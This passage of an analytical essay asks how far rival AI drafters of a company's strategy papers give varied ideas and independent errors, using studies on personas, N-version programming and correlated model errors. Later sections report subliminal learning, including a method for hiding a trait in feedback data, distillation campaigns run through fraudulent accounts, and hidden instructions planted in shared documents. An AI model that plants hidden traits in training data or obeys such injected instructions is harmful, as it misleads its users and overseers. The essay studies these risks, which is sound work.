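All of these scores depend on embeddings, which mix up wording with substance. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example from fitness ideas. Two people who recommended eating more fruit in different words scored 0.37, as if their ideas were quite different. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

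Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether wording explained the diversity gap by having a model rephrase all the human and AI ideas from their first comparison, which used GPT-4. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so most of it was a difference in substance. Deng and colleagues avoided relying on wording by sorting each fitness product by the goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form it took. Nine goals, nine needs and ten forms give 810 possible combinations, and they measured diversity by how many of these a set of ideas covered.

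The researchers compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of a model, each producing ten ideas. Some sessions had no persona, some had the persona of a well-known fitness entrepreneur, and some had an ordinary persona picked at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Others used a revision prompt, in which the model wrote ten short titles, reworked them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and then wrote out the ideas. The researchers repeated the experiment on two newer models.

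| Distinct combinations in 99 sessions | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Revision prompt | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revision prompt | 264 | 274 | 263 |

The 99 people covered 208 combinations. On the plain prompt no model covered even half as many, and the two newer models did worse than the old one. With ordinary personas and the revision prompt together, all three comfortably beat the people. (Part of that margin came from letting the model write all ten ideas at once. The advantage over personas alone shrank when it wrote them one at a time.)

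A persona changes a session's opening idea. In groups of ten plain GPT-4o sessions, the ten opening ideas covered about six distinct combinations on average, compared with nine for ten people and 9.5 for ten ordinary personas. But a persona keeps the session close to its starting point, so later ideas add fewer new categories. The revision prompt counteracts this narrowing.

The starting point matters more for rival drafts, because each drafter will offer only a few options. The trend is discouraging for anyone who plans to reuse one brief. Any ten opening ideas must cover at least three categories, one each for goal, need and form. Those from ten plain sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2 on average, so they described nearly the same product. The average was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for the people.

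The wording of a revision prompt affects how varied the ideas are. Terwiesch and colleagues also had GPT-4o revise a hundred ideas twice to make each one bolder. Diversity fell to 0.575, and many of the products acquired a scent. The prompt in the persona study asked for ideas that were both bold and different from one another, which may be why it worked. A pump maker that tells three drafters to "think bigger" could end up with three versions of the same idea.

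The evidence favours different instructions as the main source of variety. In the one study that tested both methods, giving a weaker model different instructions produced roughly as much variety as the four-developer pool. In the persona study, different instructions tripled or quadrupled the number of distinct ideas. Changing the developer made little difference to the strategy choices and added only modestly to the variety of product ideas. Combining the two methods may well produce more variety than either alone, but neither study's main comparison includes a pool with both several developers and several personas.

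This conclusion is tentative. Ideas for a fitness gadget can vary more than plans for a foundry, where the facts rule out most ideas. The studies also used 20 or 99 personas, and random selection works partly because there are so many. With only three drafters, a company would have to choose roles that are very different from each other. Deng and colleagues suggest judging a set of personas by how much the first ideas it produces vary. For the foundry, that probably means choosing a production manager, a lender and a rival castings firm rather than three celebrated chief executives.

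More varied options also do not make the estimates behind them more independent. If one model writes all three papers, it may underestimate clean-up costs in all three, whatever role it plays. A second developer's model might catch the mistake, depending on how often models from different developers make the same errors. This is a reason to use models from more than one developer even if most new options come from the briefs.

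### Variety and quality

None of this shows that the additional options are good. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas were much less varied than the students' but scored higher, averaging 46% with a plain prompt and 49% when the prompt included examples of good ideas, compared with 40% for the students' ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas out of 400. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it.

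In the battery simulation, however, the newest models agreed on a strategy that scored worse than the students' average. Drafts may be similar because the answer is obvious or because the drafters share a bias, and executives cannot tell which from the similarity alone.

Terwiesch and colleagues argue that variety is worth having in product development even if it lowers average quality, because only the best idea matters and a company can discard the rest. That holds for a strategy paper if somebody can recognise the best option and has time to read the bad ones. An option written from the point of view of a retired library campaigner may be new to the executives but useless. Deng and colleagues leave open how their methods affect feasibility and usefulness, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether their more varied prompts produced better writing.

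### Asking for the unfashionable side

Romasanta and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the problem they found. They advise executives who know that models favour differentiation to give the opposite instruction: "Make the strongest possible case for a commoditization strategy here." The prompts in their trials let the model choose a strategy, and it kept choosing the same one. If the prompt assigns the position instead, a model that almost never recommends competing on cost can still write a plan for doing so.

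They present this as advice and do not report how good the resulting cases are. A drafter could follow the instruction and still produce a weak case, much as a person might when told to play devil's advocate. Executives would then see the unfashionable option listed, but in a version nobody would choose, as happened with closure in the foundry's first paper.

When a question has two known sides, the company can commission a draft for each without knowing which side the models favour. This also protects it if the bias changes when a developer updates its model, which Romasanta and colleagues warn can happen without notice. It also avoids what they call the hybrid trap. When they let ChatGPT answer without picking a side, it often recommended pursuing both, such as low costs and a premium product, which strategy scholars have long regarded as likely to result in doing neither well. They suggest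 running a separate prompt for each option, which amounts to giving separate drafters different instructions.

It is harder to get an option that nobody at the company has thought of, and telling every drafter to avoid the obvious may not help much. Schaeffer and colleagues tried something similar. One of their prompts told models to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Another told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The personas in the other studies probably worked better because each session received a different one, whereas every session here received the same instruction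 to be different.

The pump maker is therefore most likely to hear about the buyer if it directs one drafter to a part of the problem the others will not explore. A drafter asked for the best plan that gets rid of the foundry would probably consider a sale, even if whoever wrote the request had only closure in mind. If the company instead asked three developers' models for the best way to stem the foundry's losses, all three might propose automation. To write the first request, someone has to be able to imagine the company without a foundry, and that person then holds some of the control over the agenda that the executives were trying to take away from the drafter.

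## How often separately developed models fail together

Three drafters can propose different plans for the foundry and still all underestimate the cost of cleaning up its site, or all overlook the buyer. Engineers have met this problem before. In the late 1970s, they began to consider having separate teams write the same critical software from one specification, with the finished programs voting on every output. This method, called N-version programming, assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If they do, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million.

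Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all had the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

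Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. The specification did not cause either mistake. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

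Knight and Leveson had studied only student-written versions of one small program, and they concluded that the method would be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports a more encouraging result from the same experiment. When three of the programs voted, the trio was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were worse than some single programs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that interest in the method has revived now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply.

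### Why independent work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never communicate could produce such a result. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of programmers, among all who might take the job, whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programmers picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

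P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Independence predicts only the squared mean. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which hardly ever happens.

Suppose one in five of the pump maker's decisions is unusual. A drafter misses the option that matters in 80% of the unusual decisions and 5% of the ordinary ones, or 20% overall. If two such drafters failed independently, they would both miss it 4% of the time. The variance in the miss rate across decisions adds 9 percentage points, so they both miss it 13% of the time, nearly always in the unusual decisions, where a company would most want a second draft.

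There is a way to do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*ᴬ)(mean of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second drafter struggles with a different fifth of the pump maker's decisions. Each drafter still misses the key option 20% of the time, but both miss it in fewer than 2% of decisions, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

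This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving drafters different briefs. A drafter that starts from the company's cash and one that starts from who might want its assets should have difficulty with different things. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that a very different method can be so much worse that one version from each method would fail together more often than two versions from the better method. Small differences between briefs are unlikely to be enough either, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

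Keeping teams apart can also let mistakes in the requirements go unnoticed. Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 airliner because the method would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that catches these mistakes. The pump maker can avoid most of this problem by copying Knight and Leveson, who took the students' questions by email and sent the answer to everyone whenever a question exposed a general flaw in the specification.

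### How much each extra drafter adds

The damage from shared errors depends on how executives use the drafts. They may average the drafters' estimates of a number, such as the cost of overruns, or they may rely on at least one drafter to mention an option, such as the sale.

For an average, what matters is the error correlation, *ρ*, which is the degree to which two drafters err on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If each of *n* drafters typically misses the true figure by *s*, the average of their estimates has a mean squared error of *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. With *m* fully independent drafters it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of drafters, which is the number of independent drafters that would supply as much information as the actual panel:

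*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.77, the figure from the forecasting study described below, three drafters count as about 1.2 independent drafters. Ten count as less than 1.3, and no panel can exceed 1/0.77 (about 1.3). If a single drafter's estimate of overruns is typically wrong by €10 million, averaging the estimates of three drafters would cut the error to €5.8 million if they were independent, but only to €9.2 million at a correlation of 0.77.

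The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out any constant bias that all the drafters share. Averaging does not remove such a bias, and the bias does not increase *ρ* either.

For an omission, the average is irrelevant, because the executives hear about the buyer if even one drafter mentions it. The risk is co-failure, in which every drafter omits the option that mattered. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a simple model of it. With probability *π*, something makes every drafter fail together. Otherwise each fails separately with probability *a*. The probability that all *n* fail is then

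*π* + (1 − *π*)*a*ⁿ

Suppose again that each drafter misses the key option 20% of the time. If half of those misses have a common cause, *π* is 10% and *a* is about 11%.

| Drafters | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, if half the misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Almost all the benefit of using additional AI systems comes from adding the second one. To reduce the remaining shared failures, the company has to address what causes the systems to fail together, which adding more systems does not do.

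### What the tests of language models show

Two studies from 2025 found that models from different developers share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. It compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly, so that shared correct answers would not count as similarity. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

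Models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the reason matters little to executives, because a second draft doesn't help if it repeats the first one's wrong figure.

Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

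Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to business judgment, in which twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairings themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the human ratings, because if the researchers rated one résumé too harshly, every model's rating of it would look too high.

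A similar problem affects the most quoted figure for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average was 0.78. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

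The figure does not quite support Spiro's description of the three models as a single oracle with noise. If every model gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, each has an error of −0.8, even if 20% was the true probability. If two forecasters faced only events with a true probability of 20%, and their forecasts strayed from it independently by a typical 15 percentage points, their errors as Spiro defines them would correlate at about 0.88, although they shared no mistake. The human range comes from separate research, so it may not be comparable.

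The 0.77 is still the right figure for working out how much closer to the actual outcome an average of three forecasts will be, but it cannot separate shared error from ordinary bad luck. Spiro's clearer evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A drafter with that bias might overestimate the chance that a new production line will open on time, and a second drafter would probably do the same.

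In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) avoided the problem of luck by using questions about language. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the formula for effective number gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five of the nine models would have given about 2.0 votes.

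On 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, all nine models were wrong. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent voters with the same individual records would have been right roughly 94% of the time. In two further tests, the best member did better than the panel. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

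These results probably make the panel look slightly worse than it was, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the 100 people disagreed, and the majority view is a debatable standard for those questions. Still, the nine votes counted as only two, which is discouraging for any company that hopes to settle a close question by polling more models.

### When every model is wrong

The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with any two both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. These rates fit a case in which all three are wrong together a quarter of the time and each is wrong alone a quarter of the time. They also fit a case in which all three never fail together, because a quarter of the time none is wrong, and each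 of the three possible pairs is wrong without the third model a quarter of the time.

Chen therefore counted co-failures directly, among 67 models from 21 providers that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, so co-failure was about two and a half times as common as predicted, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 3.4 times. Eighteen models that attempted 63 hard programming problems all failed on five of them, about three times the predicted rate. (An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the mathematics gap at 32 times, but that came from using the wrong kind of correlation.)

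The gap matters less to a company with a small panel. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, the prediction was accurate for pairs and got steadily worse as the subsets grew. If the pump maker relied on the pairwise figure, it would misjudge the value of three drafters only slightly, but it could badly misjudge the value of twenty.

Chen's most useful result for strategy work is that models failed together more often when a test's answer choices were removed. In the multiple-choice version, at least one of the 52 models got each of the 130 graduate-level science questions right. Chen then removed the answer choices from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five models mark the written answers. This time, every model failed the same 10 questions (12.7%). With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

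Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 52 models each picked one of four answers at random, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be less than one in a million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make co-failure look almost impossible even on questions that no model can solve. The written version of the test is the better guide because a drafter working on the foundry's options has to come up with "sell it to a competitor" without seeing it on a list.

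### Choosing drafters and catching shared errors

If choosing different developers does not guarantee different errors, a company needs another way to choose models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, proposed a method that requires no answer key. They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more two models' answers could be compressed together than separately. Texts with similar patterns compress well together. They then removed the part of the score that came only from the length of the answers and the characters in them.

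On all ten groups of test questions, pairs of models that scored as more different gave the same wrong answer less often. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. When the researchers used the score to pick panels of five models, those panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels picked at random.

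Differences in meaning, however, did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held the compression score fixed. This is a reason not to judge a panel by the variety of its proposals.

Accuracy may matter more than either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, this happens at the rate

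*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the pump maker's current drafter accepts 10% of false claims. If a second drafter were equally accurate and its errors had a correlation of 0.36 with the first's, both would accept the same 4.2% of false claims. A second drafter from another model family might have a correlation of only 0.26, but if it accepts 15% of false claims, the overlap would be 4.3%, so its lower accuracy would cancel the benefit of its lower correlation.

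Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 models whose developers publish their internal workings. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

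The formula also clarifies the trend that Kim and Goel found. If models improve from being wrong 20% of the time to 5%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.4 to 0.7, two models would be wrong together on 3.6% of questions, down from 10.4%. The company would be better off, but the second model would catch less than 30% of the first one's errors, down from almost half. So as models improve, a company benefits more from using a good drafter and less from using several.

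Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and, separately, its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. The pump maker could ask each drafter, in separate sessions, whether closing the foundry would cost more than automating it and whether it would cost less. If two drafters say yes both times, neither has a reliable view of the costs.

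The check misses any error that a model makes consistently. If two drafters both say that closure costs more and deny that it costs less, their answers look the same whether they are right or share a mistake. The researchers trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. A company that rents access to a closed model cannot use this detector because it cannot see the model's internal activity.

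### From test questions to strategy drafts

A strategy paper has no answer key, so nobody can calculate an error correlation for the paper as a whole. These studies apply better to some parts of it than to others.

The forecasts in a paper are the closest match, because a draft about the foundry also predicts things the company will later learn, such as what severance will cost, when the new machines will run and how many castings the pump lines will need. Spiro's models had only a question and a short background description, while a drafter would have the company's files. Those files should make the drafters more accurate, but they could also give them all the same wrong figures to start from.

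Chen's written science questions are probably the best available comparison for missing options, and they point to more shared failures than multiple-choice tests do. But unlike a science question, which has one right answer, a decision can have several acceptable ones. If every drafter overlooks selling the foundry, which would gain €65 million, a test would score the whole panel at zero. Yet if one drafter correctly works out the cost of closing it, the executives can still gain €25 million, which is €40 million less than the sale would have brought.

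A bigger gap in the evidence is that these studies put the same questions in the same form to every model, as if the pump maker had sent one brief to three developers. Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests that different briefs could reduce shared failures. Different instructions clearly increase the variety of ideas, but Tieman and Markou's result is a reason not to assume that more varied ideas make errors independent.

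A company could run its own test on old decisions by giving each drafter the files as they stood at the time, without the outcome, and seeing which drafters find the option that later proved best. Cases that never became public are better for this, because a model may have read about public ones in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the Metaculus questions as likely to have leaked this way.

Such a test would reveal a serious weakness but could not rule one out. If the company tried 30 old decisions and at least one drafter found the key option every time, the true rate at which all of them miss it could still be nearly 10%. Few companies have 30 comparable decisions to try. But each draft can contain dozens of forecasts, so a company that records and later checks them could estimate within a few years how correlated its drafters' errors are, provided the developers do not replace the models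 first.

### What a correlated drafter still catches

A second draft still helps. Kohli's figures imply that when one model got a question wrong, a second model picked at random got it right about 40% of the time, compared with nearly 70% if their errors had been independent. In the omission example, a second drafter cuts the chance of missing the key option from 20% to about 11%.

Chen also found a benefit from mixing models of similar accuracy. A vote among three different models was right 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than a vote among three answers from the best single model. The advantage was smaller and statistically uncertain on the mathematics problems. Mixing models of unequal quality reduced accuracy. Across all possible trios of 15 models, the majority vote on the harder questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because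 two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

Executives who have three drafts should therefore not simply choose the answer most of them give. The right answer is often among the drafts even when the majority is wrong. The best single model solved 84% of Chen's mathematics problems, but 95% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. In a separate test with 15 models, software that tried to predict which model to trust from the question alone achieved almost none of the potential gain. Executives have an advantage over that software because they can read the drafters' reasoning before they choose, although this takes time and some knowledge of castings.

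Disagreement between drafts is useful even to executives who cannot tell which one is right. Knight and Leveson mention a railway signalling system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Similarly, if the clean-up estimate is €5 million in one draft and €15 million in another, the pump maker can delay the decision and pay a surveyor to look at the site. If both estimates are €5 million, the comparison gives no warning, and the company should remember how often two models have been wrong together.

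## Training data, suppliers and briefs that rival drafters share

Two drafters might both put the foundry's clean-up at €5 million because their models learned from the same public text, because one model learned from the other, because both products run on the same model, or because both read the same out-of-date survey in the company's files. Buying from another vendor helps with only some of these causes.

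*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sorts such causes into six dimensions. The paper is about software security, where one family of models may now write a program, defend it and test it for flaws. It offers definitions and hypotheses, not new experiments, but its dimensions apply easily to strategy drafters.

| Dimension | What rival drafters may share | Does a different vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
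| Data | Public text that both models learned from | Usually not |
| Lineage | A base model, or a common teacher | Partly |
| Training and vendor | Feedback data, methods and test suites | Yes |
| Tools and context | Search tools, instructions, company files | No |
| Method of checking | Reliance on a model's judgement, where a calculation would do | No |
| Standard of judgement | The brief | No |

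Engineers have usually judged independence by organisational separation. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, describes independent checkers as technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two firms can meet all three conditions and still license the same model or train on the same text.

### Public text

Developers train their models on large, overlapping parts of the public internet, so the models can pick up the same habits and mistakes. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 programs that nine models wrote in C. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

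*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examines at what stage of training a model's answers to open-ended writing tasks become so alike. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics, so it had probably learned those favourites from the text used to train the base model.

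They then tried to change the model's favourite comparisons. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers, and it adopted none of the food metaphors they tried. They had to repeat an implausible metaphor five to seven times before the model adopted it. But a single example of the comparison it already preferred raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

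If strategy advice behaves the same way, a vendor that fine-tunes a general model on a few hundred restructuring plans may mostly bring out what the model would have recommended anyway. That is far from certain, because the experiment used one small model and one kind of sentence. Fortier and colleagues also found that how often a comparison appears in the training text doesn't by itself predict whether it wins, so shared text is only part of the explanation.

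Training text may also pass on human biases. Spiro reports that before ChatGPT's launch, the errors of Metaculus forecasters varied by topic in much the same way as the three language models' errors later did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited this pattern from people. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared for questions that closed after the launch.

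### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. When a developer distills a competitor's model, two drafters that seem separate can be teacher and student, and the student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills.

The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

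Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so it is not a neutral source. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. In June, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a further accusation against operators linked to Alibaba in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

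Companies outside China also distill rivals' models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk conceded to OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk v. Altman trial that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. His admission is better evidence than a rival's accusation, because he had nothing to gain by making it. ByteDance, by contrast, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

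It is unclear how much this matters for strategy drafts. Most of the exchanges Anthropic describes concerned coding and the use of software tools, and a student model could learn to write code from Claude without learning its views on foundries. DeepSeek's campaign is more worrying because, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as the reward for training another model. A model trained that way learns the grader's preferences, which could include a preference for one kind of plan.

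Outsiders can sometimes identify a distilled model's teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the model with an earlier version of itself. The method measures how much more probability the later version assigns to text written by each of several candidate teachers. The teacher whose text shows the largest increase is the likely source. The method was almost always right on 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers for each. Using the later version's probabilities alone was no better than guessing.

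Among models already on the market, the test matched QwQ-32B most closely to DeepSeek-R1. Rawat and colleagues had trouble designing their experiments because so many models may already have learned from one another. They also assume that each model has a single teacher, and they need the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which a company that buys a finished drafting product will seldom have. Most customers will still have to rely on news reports and guesswork to identify a model's teachers.

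### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs can pass on undesirable traits even after filtering the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. For example, the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats.

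The effect occurs between a teacher model and a student model "as long as both share a base model", according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same internal settings, or weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, including those that produce the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this condition. Its experiments passed number data in both directions between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, with teachers that favoured cats, dogs or tigers. The largest increase in a student's preference was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and most preferences did not rise at all.

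More recent work has weakened the condition without removing it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training text, text order, size and architecture of small base models. They found some transfer in every case, though it was usually far weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of the training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

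The difference between related and unrelated models largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information than the words themselves. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base model. (Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they retrained all of a model's weights, so it is not just a by-product of LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on.)

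These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and nobody has shown that a preference for automation can pass from one strategy drafter to another. The risk is greatest when a vendor builds several drafters from one base model and uses one of them to write training data for the others. The pump maker might buy a "finance" drafter and an "operations" drafter from such a vendor, and both could favour the same plans for a reason that nobody could find by reading the training data.

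Feedback data is another possible source of shared leanings. Developers commonly show a model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a way to hide a trait in such data without writing any new text. The method instructs a model to show the trait, then keeps only the existing pairs where the instruction makes the model favour the winning answer more strongly. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in the student models, four of which were unrelated to the model used for selection. Two developers that buy the same feedback data could therefore give their models the same leaning, even if their base models are unrelated.

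It is harder to say whether similar feedback methods and benchmarks explain the errors that today's models share. Spiro suggests that developers who train for "helpfulness" may converge on similar habits, but does not separate this effect from those of shared text or similar architecture. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after the first round of instruction training, and that the later rounds, which use ranked answers and rewards, made them only slightly more so. Feedback therefore looks like the smaller cause, at least of similarity in ideas.

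### One model under several names

Models built on the same base model can make nearly all the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models on one leaderboard typically shared 60% of their wrong answers. On the same leaderboard, a Llama model that handles images shared 97% with the text model on which its developer had based it. Comparing a first draft with a second from such a closely related model would reveal almost none of the first draft's errors.

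Customers may not know which products share a model. Suppose four developers supply the models behind all strategy software, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the products. Even with many products on sale, a company that bought three without asking which models they used would get three different models only 30% of the time.

When a developer updates a model, all the products that use the new version may start to favour automation, or stop favouring it, at the same time. A company that saw three drafters change their advice in one month might mistake the update for a change in the facts.

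Drafters that share a cloud host can go offline together, which matters on the day before a board meeting, but sharing a host does not make them wrong about the same things. A common investor need not affect their errors either, but it could reduce the developers' desire to outdo each other, which is part of the case for rival drafts. Both are worth asking a vendor about, after asking which model it uses.

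### Search tools, company files and the brief

Even drafters with unrelated models can repeat the same out-of-date survey if they search the same archive. A shared search tool that ranks a misleading article first would also lead them to the same error, as would a shared document with hidden instructions to the AI systems that read it. Ghanem lists such hidden instructions among the flaws that a common toolchain copies into every role.

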